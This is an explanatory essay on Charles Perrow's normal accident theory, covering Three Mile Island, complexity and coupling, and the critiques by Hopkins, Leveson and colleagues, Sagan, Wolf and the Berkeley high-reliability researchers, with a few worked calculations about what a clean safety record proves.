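# Critiques of Perrow's Normal Accident Theory and What They Mean for AI

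## What did Perrow claim, and what counts as a normal accident?

Normal accident theory tries to explain why some hazardous technologies have accidents that nobody foresaw. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist of organisations, developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, first in a paper for the President's Commission that investigated the accident and then in a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984; second edition 1999). He argues that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will sooner or later have an accident that good design, training and management could not have prevented. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can affect one another in unplanned or hidden ways, and tight coupling means that the system has so little slack that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others.

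Perrow's position was unusual. John Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) recounts that until the late 1970s the causes of technological disasters were almost entirely a matter for engineers. The British sociologist Barry Turner then found that disasters tended to follow ignored warnings, which suggested that a more attentive organisation could in principle avoid them. Most later research kept that assumption, but Perrow dropped it for one class of accident.

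Perrow states his argument most compactly in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. Nothing that people build and run is perfect. Faults can occur in the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment. Builders know this and add backups, buffers and alarms, which cope well with failures that happen one at a time. But occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that no designer or trainer anticipated. The interaction can defeat the safeguards and confuse the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the interaction can bring down part or all of it.

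Designers cannot list all the dangerous combinations of failures beforehand because there are too many. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF points out in *Organisational Accidents and Resilience Organisations* that failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method, examines one component at a time, while the possible combinations of three or four failures vastly outnumber the components. A plant with 1,000 valves has 1,000 possible single valve failures, but about half a million possible pairs and 166 million possible sets of three. Nearly all of these are harmless, and any particular one is very improbable. But Downer argues that with enough interacting parts, some billion-to-one coincidence becomes almost inevitable. This argument is qualitative, and how soon the accident comes depends on how many of the combinations are dangerous and how long the system runs.

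Extra safeguards do not necessarily help either. Perrow draws on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who traced many common-mode failures (one cause disabling several components at once) to design complexity. Engineers had often added that complexity to prevent such failures.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow calls an interaction complex if it falls outside the expected sequence of production and operators cannot see it or cannot immediately understand it. If a crane operator sees the cable fail above a boiler, the interaction is unplanned but not complex, because he knows what will happen next. Perrow calls ordinary, comprehensible interactions linear, and his article pairs the features that make a system more complex with those that make it more linear.

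| More complex | More linear |
|---|---|
| Parts close together | Parts far apart |
| Connections that serve several components at once | Connections with one dedicated use |
| Interlinked subsystems | Separate subsystems |
| Few possible substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Many feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Several controls that affect one another | Separate controls, each with one purpose |
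| Indirect readings, from which operators must infer what is happening | Direct information |
| Limited understanding of the process | Extensive understanding |

In one of the book's cases, closeness alone connected a ship's cargo to its engines, though nobody had designed a connection between them. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, heading up the Mississippi, scraped a submerged wreck, and the gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it. It then leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

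Complexity in this sense has little to do with sophistication. Perrow counts the manufacture of F-16 fighters as linear and a university as complex. Complexity is also a matter of degree, because most interactions in any system are linear. An Ohio University course review of *Normal Accidents* gives rough figures of 90% linear interactions in the systems most prone to system accidents and 99% in others.

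Coupling mostly describes how much time and room for manoeuvre a system allows. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps must come in a fixed order, only one method will reach the goal, and there is little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. Recovery then depends on buffers, backups and substitutes that designers provided in advance, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise them. Three Mile Island's steam generators are an example of tight coupling, since they could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in other makers' designs. The staff still managed to improvise by keeping coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed to cool the core, one of which ran for days.

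Perrow places 23 kinds of system on a chart of the two properties. A nuclear plant has complex interactions and tight coupling, so trouble can confuse the operators and spread faster than they can respond. A dam is also tightly coupled, because nobody can isolate a failing section, but it is linear, so engineers can understand what has gone wrong even when they cannot stop it. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Its members affect one another in many unplanned ways, which Perrow says universities value, but someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled. A fault in the middle does not interact in surprising ways with a fault near the end, and the manufacturer can usually switch materials, methods or suppliers.

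A system's place on Perrow's chart reflects a tendency, so marine transport is on the linear side despite the tanker. Systems can also move on the chart. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in narrow lanes with rules for separation, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. So in Perrow's theory, normal accidents are inevitable for a particular design, and an industry may escape that inevitability by redesigning its systems. His article also suggests new candidates for normal accidents, including global financial markets, genetic engineering, hospital procedures and software failures.

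### Three Mile Island as Perrow tells it

The reactor had two water circuits. The primary circuit carried heat away from the core and passed it to the secondary circuit, whose steam drove the turbine. Perrow counts four failures, and the Ohio review gives them in order:

1. The pumps feeding the secondary circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked through a seal and caused a false signal. The turbine shut down and heat began to build up.
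2. Emergency pumps started, but against two closed valves. Maintenance staff had left them shut two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. They found the problem eight minutes later.
3. As pressure rose in the primary circuit a relief valve opened, as it should have. It then stuck open.
4. A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve had closed. In fact it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

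All of this took thirteen seconds. Three of the four failures had happened before, and the other was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow thought the staff would have easily handled any one of them if it had happened on its own. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out about 32,000 gallons of coolant, a third of the total.

Meanwhile, the operators had contradictory readings. Pressure in the core was low, but readings from the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure in the primary circuit, were high and climbing. No instrument measured the water level in the core. The operators had been trained to avoid filling the pressuriser completely, because without its cushion of steam a shock wave in the water can break pipes. So when the emergency injection pumps began flooding the circuit with cold water, they cut the flow back. This left the core short of water, because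 water was also escaping through a valve they believed was shut. More than half of the core melted, and Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* gives the same account of the stuck valve, the misleading indicator, the missing gauge and the decision to reduce the flow. It adds that the small radioactive releases had no detectable effects on health. But it lists worker errors among the causes, and the President's Commission put most of the blame on the operators.

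Perrow rejects this in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), where he calls most such mistakes "retrospective errors", judgements that become errors only once the outcome is known. He has good evidence in this case. Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, had debated for months before the accident whether to tell plants to leave the injection pumps running, because some of the firm's experts shared the operators' fear of overfilling the pressuriser. After the accident the firm sent out that instruction. Another plant followed it several months later with dangerous results, and the guidance moved back towards the old rule.

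The same history also poses a problem for Perrow. The firm was debating the matter because a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the injection. An engineer investigated and wrote a memo urging a warning to other plants, but the warning had still not gone out when Three Mile Island failed in March 1979. Perrow replies that warnings stand out only after an accident: the regulator was receiving about 2,000 event reports a year, and the manager who held up the memo had more pressing safety work. That is a fair point about warnings in general, but it is less persuasive about a memo that described the same mistake the Three Mile Island operators later made. Andrew Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, later questioned whether the theory fits the accident it was built on.

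### System accidents and component failure accidents

Perrow uses "normal accident" as a synonym for "system accident", his more usual term for an accident in which several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. In a component failure accident, one or more parts, units or subsystems fail and the consequences follow an expected path. Both kinds begin with a failure, but they differ in whether the designers and properly trained operators could have anticipated what followed. Neither the death toll nor the number of failed parts determines which kind an accident is.

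Most accidents, even in complex and tightly coupled systems, are component failure accidents. Perrow classes the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan as one. A piece of zirconium that the builders had added as a safety device came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The Ohio review also reports his estimates for the American nuclear industry, which at the time filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. About 90% were incidents, in which the damage went no further than a part or unit. He thought perhaps 5% to 10% of the remaining 300 or so were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, nearly all of them minor.

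The definition excludes most of the famous disasters. Perrow did not classify the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the gas release at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as system accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in every case. He later said the same of Fukushima in his essay *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), noting that the plant's operator had admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. He describes a normal accident there as one where "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the system fails anyway.

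By that standard, Three Mile Island is a doubtful example. Perrow writes in the encyclopedia article that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He was alarmed that an accident would have come eventually even if they had. His central claim is therefore about the risk that would remain under good management, but he illustrates it with a plant that, by his own account, was not well managed.

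The two kinds of accident are also less distinct in practice than by definition. Perrow blames the persistence of preventable accidents on production pressure, investigations that look no further than the operators, and owners who can pass the costs to the public. Production pressure also causes more small failures, any of which can interact with others unexpectedly.

Perrow uses "normal" to describe a property of the system, not how often accidents happen. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes in the book. In 1981 he called these accidents infrequent "but far from rare" and expected about sixteen more serious nuclear accidents or near accidents in the United States within five years. By the time of the book, he called them "uncommon, even rare". Catastrophes are rarer still, because they also require bad luck outside the plant: a large release, the wrong wind, and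 people nearby who have had no warning. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but none met the other conditions.

### The control dilemma

Perrow also argues that no ordinary form of organisation suits a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Disturbances spread fast in a tightly coupled system, so the response must be immediate and coordinated, and only the people at the top can see the whole system. That calls for central authority and drilled procedures that staff follow without discussion. But complex interactions produce situations that no procedure covers. The people closest to the equipment are the ones who can work out what is happening, and they need the freedom to set the manual aside. SINTEF applies this argument to the systems on the chart. A dam needs central control, a university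 needs local discretion, an assembly line can manage with either, and a nuclear plant needs both at once.

In 1979, the operators who cut back the injection were doing what a central authority had trained them to do, but the rule was wrong for the accident they were in. More latitude might have helped them, or it might have used up minutes that the plant did not have.

SINTEF summarises Perrow's conclusion as saying that an organisation cannot be centralised and decentralised at the same time, so nobody can control such a system effectively. Perrow is a little more careful. His article calls the combination "difficult, and perhaps impossible", and his book says that after going over the problem endlessly, "we could not find a way to have both". He did find that designers and managers usually err towards centralisation. The only remedy he saw was massive redesign, which would reduce efficiency,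 and he was prepared to give up the technology where the potential for catastrophe was great enough. The "perhaps" is important because researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technologies for long periods with almost no serious failures, believe they have seen both kinds of control working together.

Critics make three main complaints about the theory. The first is that it is vague, because complexity and coupling are hard to measure and the two kinds of accident are hard to tell apart. The second is that no observation could falsify it, because a long safe record may only mean that the accident has not happened yet. The third is that it is fatalistic, a complaint Dulac, Marais and Leveson make in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011). They credit Perrow with identifying what makes systems dangerous but judge his conclusion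 "overly pessimistic".

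## Is the theory too vague to apply or to refute?

In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that Perrow's theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too ill-defined to make clear which accidents it covers, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. He also argued that attempts to expand the theory with ideas from organisational sociology have replaced it, and that it has little relevance to policy. This last charge is bound up with whether Perrow is too fatalistic. Hopkins's view had hardened by 2014, when he called it a theory that "fails to explain any real accident" in *Issues in safety science*.

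### A theory of very few accidents

Perrow concedes much of the point about scope. He excluded most of the famous disasters from the theory himself, and his rough figures for the American nuclear industry imply that system accidents made up only 0.5% to 1% of reported events. A narrow theory can still be useful if it explains the worst accidents, but so far this one has not. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the system accidents in chemical plants, aircraft and ships caused deaths and damage but no catastrophes, and those at nuclear plants other than Three Mile Island were close calls. Bhopal, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by Perrow's count, was the kind of accident he considers preventable. His case for giving up some technologies therefore depends on the possibility of a system accident causing a catastrophe, which has not yet happened.

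SINTEF cites Hopkins as arguing that most recent major accidents had little to do with a mismatch between the technology and how centralised the organisation was. Hopkins also argued in 2001 that Three Mile Island, which Perrow could still claim even if he accepted that point, was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. He thinks management failures, particularly failures to communicate information, readily explain it, as they explain a wide variety of other disasters. He adds that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that the management explanation does this equally well.

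After the Davis-Besse incident, a warning memo never reached other plants, which fits Hopkins's reading. The National Academies also blamed a regulatory process that "lulled management into neglecting its own responsibilities", poorly trained operators, and machinery that was hard to handle. But the last of these is close to what Perrow means by complexity.

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow objects to explanations of this kind because investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame them, but nobody examines the plants that had A and B and no accident. This objection is weaker against the Davis-Besse memo, which described the operators' mistake in advance. Whether the memo makes Three Mile Island a component failure accident depends on whose foresight counts, which Perrow's definition leaves open. An engineer at the manufacturer had foreseen the danger, but the people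 who trained the operators had not warned them about it.

But Hopkins's 2014 verdict goes too far. Even without Three Mile Island, Perrow has smaller cases, such as the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, where oil reached the engine room by a route nobody had thought of.

### Scoring complexity and coupling

Applying the theory requires deciding how complex and how tightly coupled a system is. Perrow lists the relevant features but gives no rule for weighing them against one another. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, quotes Hopkins's complaint about "the absence of criteria for measuring complexity and coupling". It is also disputed whether the two properties are independent. Dulac and colleagues hold that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity, although Perrow's dams, which are tightly coupled and linear, suggest that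 it doesn't always.

SINTEF ran into these problems when it applied the theory to two Norwegian accidents. At Åsta, two trains collided on a single-track line that had neither automatic train control nor an effective way for controllers to reach the crews. Railways are tightly coupled, because trains cannot swerve, and mostly linear, because anyone who knows how the switches are set can predict where a train will go. A single error caused the collision, and several people had warned of such an accident, so it looks like a component failure accident. But SINTEF could also argue that the railway had let train crews operate autonomously when its tight coupling required central control, a mismatch of the kind Perrow describes.

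The other case was a gas blow-out at the Snorre A offshore platform. The staff who planned the work on the well had not thought it particularly complex or dangerous. Once the crew lost control of the well, they had to infer what was happening from vague symptoms, until somebody saw gas coming up through the sea. They needed more drilling mud to control the well, but a supply vessel might have ignited the gas, and the main power needed to pump the mud was off to avoid the same risk. SINTEF concludes that complexity and coupling can change during an event, as the organisational theorist Karl Weick had argued about the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a system can become complex during an accident, scoring it beforehand predicts little, and analysts who wait until afterwards can hardly be wrong.

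Perrow's definition of an accident is also a problem because it requires a failure. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point to the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which no part failed. The landing legs generated spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The software interpreted the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The designers had overlooked this interaction between the legs and the software. A strict reading of Perrow would exclude the loss, even though it is a very clear case of an unforeseen interaction.

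Leveson and colleagues mainly criticize the chart. They argue that if Perrow were right, the industries he rates as complex and tightly coupled should have the highest accident rates. But nobody has accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon in more than sixty years, and commercial aircraft have a very low accident rate. Mining and much of manufacturing, which are lower on the chart, are more dangerous.

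Part of this argument fails. Its examples of dangerous manufacturing are oil refineries and chemical plants, but Perrow lists chemical plants separately from manufacturing, among the complex and tightly coupled systems where he would expect trouble. Deaths in mines do not count against him either, because he expects mines to have component failure accidents. The relevant comparison would be between rates of system accidents alone, and it would require an agreed way to distinguish them from component failure accidents.

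Leveson and colleagues' objection about hazards is stronger. A hazard is the condition or event to be avoided, such as a toxic release, and Perrow's chart covers only how likely accidents are. Perrow noticed that bakeries transform materials, as chemical plants do, but are not high-risk, and he attributed this to their linear interactions. Leveson and colleagues reply that a bakery could have any number of complex interactions and still be safe from explosions and other high-energy events. They argue that comparing the likelihood of accidents makes sense only among systems with similar hazards.

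Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow gives each industry a single position, although designs within it vary. For instance, he rates space missions as tightly coupled, but spacecraft designs are very conservative and loosely coupled. Perrow's own evidence supports this objection, since he writes in *Accidents, Normal* that Canada's reactors are reportedly more forgiving and safer than American ones, though far less efficient. Leveson and colleagues would score each design on its actual features, with separate measures for different types of complexity and coupling.

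Perrow himself recognized the most serious problem, which is that his scheme may be circular. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues reproduce, he admits that he may have inferred each system's complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. If air traffic control causes few accidents, an analyst may assume that it cannot be very complex and tightly coupled, then look for evidence to support that. Because he had developed the scheme by examining these same systems, he saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity". Testing the scheme would require more rigorous concepts and systems he had not already examined.

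Perrow's reaction to the year 2000 computer problem illustrates the danger. Many people had feared that date errors would set off cascades of failures, but the failures stayed isolated. He gave much of the credit to repairs made beforehand, but also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. He may well have been right, but a defender could keep the theory in the same way, by lowering the estimate of coupling whenever an expected accident fails to happen.

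### Extension or replacement?

Hopkins's charge about extensions concerns attempts to add interest groups, power and other ideas from organisational sociology. The description fits the work of the political scientist Scott Sagan, who published a study of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system in 1993. As Perrow recounts in *Accidents, Normal*, Sagan gave more weight to bounded rationality and group interests. Bounded rationality, the limits on what people can notice and work out, can leave an organisation in uncertain conditions matching solutions to problems almost at random. The interests of the many groups inside the nuclear defence system made training ineffective, often prevented learning from accidents, and put safety behind production pressures and "macho" values. Perrow welcomed both as additional reasons why accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable.

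Hopkins has a point, because every organisation has limited attention and competing groups. If these explain an accident, complexity and coupling may add nothing to the explanation. Perrow answers that risky systems magnify both problems. Researchers could test this by comparing similar organisational faults in simple and complex systems, but Perrow does not make this comparison.

Perrow stretches the theory further when he discusses Lee Clarke's study of an 18-storey government building in Binghamton, New York, that was contaminated with dioxins. The accident was a simple component failure. Organisations then fought over its cause, its risks and who would control the clean-up, and Perrow concludes that a whole field of organisations can have a system accident. "Replace" seems a fair word for that, since the term now covers disputes between organisations as well as interactions between technical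 components.

### Can any observation count against it?

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that the perspective does not appear to be falsifiable, for two reasons. First, a system may still have a normal accident however long it has gone without one. Second, whether an event was a normal accident depends on how the analyst defines the system. In the Three Mile Island case, the engineer who wrote the memo was part of the system if it included the manufacturer, but not if it was only the plant.

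We can at least calculate how much a clean record proves. Suppose accidents are independent and happen at a constant rate of *r* per plant-year. The probability of no accidents in *n* plant-years is then e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* plant-years without an accident, we can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

Twenty plant-years without an accident therefore rule out only rates above 0.15 a year, or about one accident every seven years. A plant that averages one accident every fifty years has a 67% chance of going twenty years without one. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand years would take about 3,000 accident-free plant-years. By the same rule, sixty years without an accidental nuclear detonation rule out only rates above about one every twenty years for the world's arsenals combined, so that record is weaker evidence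 against Perrow than it first appears.

The claim that accidents are "inevitable" is even harder to contradict, because it sets no minimum rate. If *r* is above zero, the probability of at least one accident approaches certainty the longer the system runs. This holds even if *r* is one accident in a million years, and it holds for linear systems too. Perrow's 1981 forecast for American reactors did give a number and a deadline. Five years without an accident or near accident would have refuted it, although people could disagree about which events count as near accidents.

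Silvast and Kelman nonetheless want people to keep teaching the theory and considering it when they design and operate technology. They argue that even if it is a truism, society does not accept it as one and so sets itself up for continual catastrophic failures. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a warning, but a truism about all systems cannot help anyone decide which technologies to worry about. Perrow needs the comparative claim for that: system accidents are more frequent where complexity and coupling are higher. Data could show that claim to be false.

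### Attempts to test the comparative claim

In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries*, Wolf (2001) noted that few researchers had tested the theory since Perrow's book appeared, and presented a statistical test. In his doctoral research, as Sammarco describes it, Wolf modelled a refinery as a network of process units, the pipes between them, and the points where pipes connect or where staff monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. He used this model to calculate an index of complexity, the maximum number of states the refinery could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous materials and more fires and explosions.

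In a further study, *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. This time he looked at each refinery's resources, which he associated with coupling. The link makes sense in Perrow's terms, since tight coupling is partly a lack of slack. Wolf found a statistically significant relationship (p = 0.01) between resources and the number of accidental releases of hazardous substances.

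These studies avoid two of the faults in Perrow's chart, because the plants have similar hazards and Wolf scored them individually. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow praised them for supporting and even extending his theory. But "validated" is too strong. An index based on the number of units, pipes and connections will tend to rise with the size of a refinery, and a bigger refinery has more places to leak even if every leak is simple. Wolf also counted releases of all kinds, most of which Perrow would class as component failure accidents. A better test would compare refineries of similar size and count only the releases in which failures had interacted unexpectedly. The correlation also doesn't test whether accidents are inevitable, because it would look the same whether or not the best refineries were bound to have one eventually.

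Wolf also suggests that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions, not only from the manufacturing process. If so, the difference between Perrow's view and Hopkins's is less clear than either makes it. For example, a refinery that has cut its spare staff and equipment is both more tightly coupled and badly managed.

Sammarco, an engineer in the US government's mine safety research programme, tried to measure a system's complexity from its requirements, before anyone had built it. He mapped the dependencies between variables in a computerised office lighting system and calculated 15 measures of three features from Perrow's list: interconnections, common-mode connections and multiple controls. Thirty-two volunteers then used simulations of a more complex and a less complex version of the system. They rated how predictable and usable each version was, and how easily they could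 observe what it was doing. Sammarco discarded the data from four volunteers whose almost uniformly high ratings conflicted with observers' notes.

The more complex version did worse on all three ratings. In one scenario, its median score for predictability was 2.42 out of 5, compared with 4.38 for the simpler version. Five of the 15 measures correlated with the ratings, and the strongest correlation was for a count of the independent paths through part of the map.

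Sammarco studied one system, and his volunteers were mostly technical staff from his own institute. He recorded no accidents, and he cautions that nobody can predict outcomes from the measures alone. He tested an early step in Perrow's argument, the claim that complex interactions make it harder for operators to understand what a system is doing. His method also partly solves the problem in Perrow's footnote, because the scores come from the system's requirements rather than its accident record.

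## Do organisations with good safety records prove Perrow too fatalistic?

Hopkins's last of five criticisms in 1999 was that the theory is "of very limited policy relevance". If accidents will happen whatever managers do, the theory gives managers little they can act on. Perrow invited this reading and was still writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2011) that normal accidents "will inevitably occur" in complex, tightly coupled systems despite the best attempts to prevent them. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), which discusses Hopkins's work on the Longford gas plant accident in Australia, contrasts this pessimism with Hopkins's more pragmatic approach. For instance, Hopkins reported that Australia, Britain and the EU were adopting "safety case" regulation, which requires a company to identify its hazards and show the regulator how it will control them.

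Perrow does give policy advice. According to the Ohio University review of his book, he plots technologies by their potential for catastrophe and the cost of replacing them, then divides them into three groups. He would abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict DNA research and some marine transport, and tolerate but improve the rest, including chemical plants, mining and air traffic control.

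Hopkins's charge partly applies to this scheme, because complexity and coupling have little influence on how Perrow classifies technologies. His measure of catastrophic potential includes component failure accidents, so he could argue for abandoning nuclear power even if system accidents never happened. He also rates chemical plants as complex and tightly coupled, yet puts them in the mildest category because they would be expensive for society to replace.

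They matter more in his later advice. In *Accidents, Normal* he recommends making companies bear the cost of their accidents, running smaller operations, moving them away from cities, and decoupling their parts. For example, he sees no engineering reason to store spent nuclear fuel on top of a reactor, where a power failure in the plant could set it off. He also writes that almost all the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become more linear or more loosely coupled. Perrow is fatalistic about whether good management can make up for a dangerous design, not about technology in general.

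### The Berkeley studies

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to run hazardous technologies safely. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) names three of them, which are Pacific Gas & Electric's electricity grid, American air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) reported that American controllers had handled aircraft more than 75 million times a year for five years without a midair collision between aircraft they were keeping apart by radar.

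La Porte and Consolini presented these records as data that existing theory had trouble explaining, not as a disproof of Perrow. Rochlin and colleagues also read Perrow's theory more broadly than he did. They thought Bhopal and Chernobyl met his criteria for a normal accident, but he excluded both as avoidable. A good safety record is harder to reconcile with their broad reading than with his narrower one.

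Five years at 75 million a year is 375 million handlings. By the 3/*n* rule, no collisions in that time puts the collision rate below about 8 per billion handlings, with 95% confidence. That is extremely reassuring for a passenger but much less so for the system as a whole, because at 75 million handlings a year a rate of 8 per billion would still produce 0.6 collisions a year, or one every 20 months. The huge number of flights does not lower this yearly limit. Five years without a collision cannot rule out one every five or ten years, and Perrow's theory predicts only that one will happen eventually.

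The carrier figures concern a more specific task, setting the four engines that brake the cables used to catch landing aircraft. Crews must set each engine to suit the aircraft's weight. A setting for too heavy an aircraft can tear off the tailhook, and one for too light an aircraft can let the plane roll off the end of the deck. A carrier handles 8,000 to 10,000 landings in a six-to-eight-month deployment. The *Enterprise* recorded its 250,000th landing in April 1987, while the researchers were aboard. That represents about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had ever caused the loss of an aircraft on the ship.

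That puts the rate of such losses below about three per million settings. Rochlin and colleagues estimated one serious error per million from the memories of experienced crew, who thought that six or seven had occurred in the whole fleet over twenty years. The Navy did not document errors that somebody caught in time, so we can't tell how often the checks prevented a loss. A wrongly set engine is also a component failure with a predictable result, which Perrow agrees good organisations can prevent. Dulac and colleagues say, without giving figures, that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities.

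The way the researchers chose their cases is also a problem. Karlene Roberts, one of the Berkeley group, proposed counting an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that a hazardous activity could go wrong at almost any second, so nearly every organisation still in business would qualify. Leveson and colleagues add that studying only organisations with good records cannot show that their practices caused those records. The Berkeley group did not visit organisations that had the same good habits but still had an accident. Perrow made a similar complaint about accident investigators, saying they never visit plants that had the same faults but no accident.

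### Shifting authority

Perrow thought that a complex, tightly coupled system needs central and local control at once and cannot have both. The carriers seemed to have both, at different times. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, and Rochlin and colleagues expected a stream of formal orders. They found a much flatter organisation during flight operations. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flying if he saw a danger, and nobody would punish him for being wrong. Officers planned the next day's flights by arguing and bargaining across units, and appealed to a superior only when they were stuck. One senior officer described these ways of working, which changed with the task, as "overlays" on the formal organisation.

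Crews also checked one another constantly. Up to a dozen people around the ship might be listening while a team set the arresting gear. They mostly reacted to anything that sounded out of place rather than following every word.

All this took a lot of practice. Nearly the whole crew changed every forty months or so, and the researchers described the ship as one gigantic school. On one carrier, the Navy cut two weeks from the training period to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise in mid-ocean. The researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. This is some of their best evidence that organisation matters, because it shows what happened when the Navy reduced one of the supposed causes of reliability. However, the evidence comes from only one ship, and the researchers judged the risk by eye.

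Leveson and colleagues point out that the sailor's authority is limited to stopping a landing, which is almost always safe at sea with little other traffic. He does not need to know what the rest of the system is doing. A pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may need to know, and some have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The operators at Three Mile Island had no clearly safe choice between leaving the injection pumps on and cutting them back. Giving front-line staff more authority solves the control dilemma only when a safe action exists and they can recognise it.

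### Favourable conditions

The Berkeley organisations had other advantages. La Porte and Consolini wrote that these organisations worked with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" and that their leaders agreed on the importance of both safety and performance. The organisations also had ample resources, and outsiders watched them closely. In peacetime, a carrier could postpone flying in bad weather.

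NASA's space shuttle programme had few of these advantages. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, in some cases only if a backup failed too. At any one time, NASA had over 3,000 waivers that let it fly with unresolved problems. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the external tank during launch, and still did not fully understand why. Before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, managers gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down to a space station deadline. Telling NASA to put safety first would not have helped much, because an agency that always did so would never launch anything.

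Dulac and colleagues go further and argue that nearly full knowledge is incompatible with interactive complexity, so the Berkeley organisations cannot have been complex in Perrow's sense. That conclusion is hasty, because Rochlin and colleagues wrote that nobody, on or off a carrier, could know the content and sequence of every task, and that probably no one in the Navy was familiar with them all. The crew understood the machinery well but had a much harder time grasping how thousands of people's jobs fitted together. If that counts as complexity, carriers remain a partial counterexample to Perrow.

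They still had accidents. The *Enterprise* struck Bishop Rock off San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the crew was doing a difficult exercise that combined parts of two usually separate ones. Dulac and colleagues cite the grounding as a sign of how combat stress affects reliability. But it happened in training, so it is better evidence that even peacetime pressure can weaken the conditions that reliability depends on.

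### Near misses and redundancy

In *The limits of safety* (1993), Sagan also tested the two schools against each other, using American nuclear weapons as the case. The case ought to favour the optimists, since the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and no weapon had ever detonated by mistake. But Sagan found many close calls, including one in which an unstable pilot deliberately turned on both arming switches for his aircraft's nuclear bombs.

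Several of these incidents came from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells one from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where an Atlas missile was ready for a test launch when the alert began. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base, then fired the test missile on schedule, apparently without considering how this would look to Moscow. Two days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. Somebody had been running a test tape of a simulated attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. The false alarm looks very much like a small system accident, because neither event was dangerous alone and the combination confused the operators.

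Sagan also argued that redundancy can make a system more dangerous. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. One purpose of such flights was to watch the base, so that commanders could tell a breakdown from an attack if the radar went silent. If a bomb had gone off, commanders would have lost contact with both the base and the aircraft, just as they would have in an attack, so the backup could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent.

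He gave three reasons why backups add less safety than expected. One cause can disable several of them, people take less care when they think others are checking, and organisations take bigger risks when they feel protected. The *Challenger* disaster illustrates the first and last reasons. Leveson and colleagues recount that the failure of the primary O-ring, a rubber seal in the shuttle's booster, led the backup to fail too, and that managers decided to launch in the cold partly because they trusted the backup.

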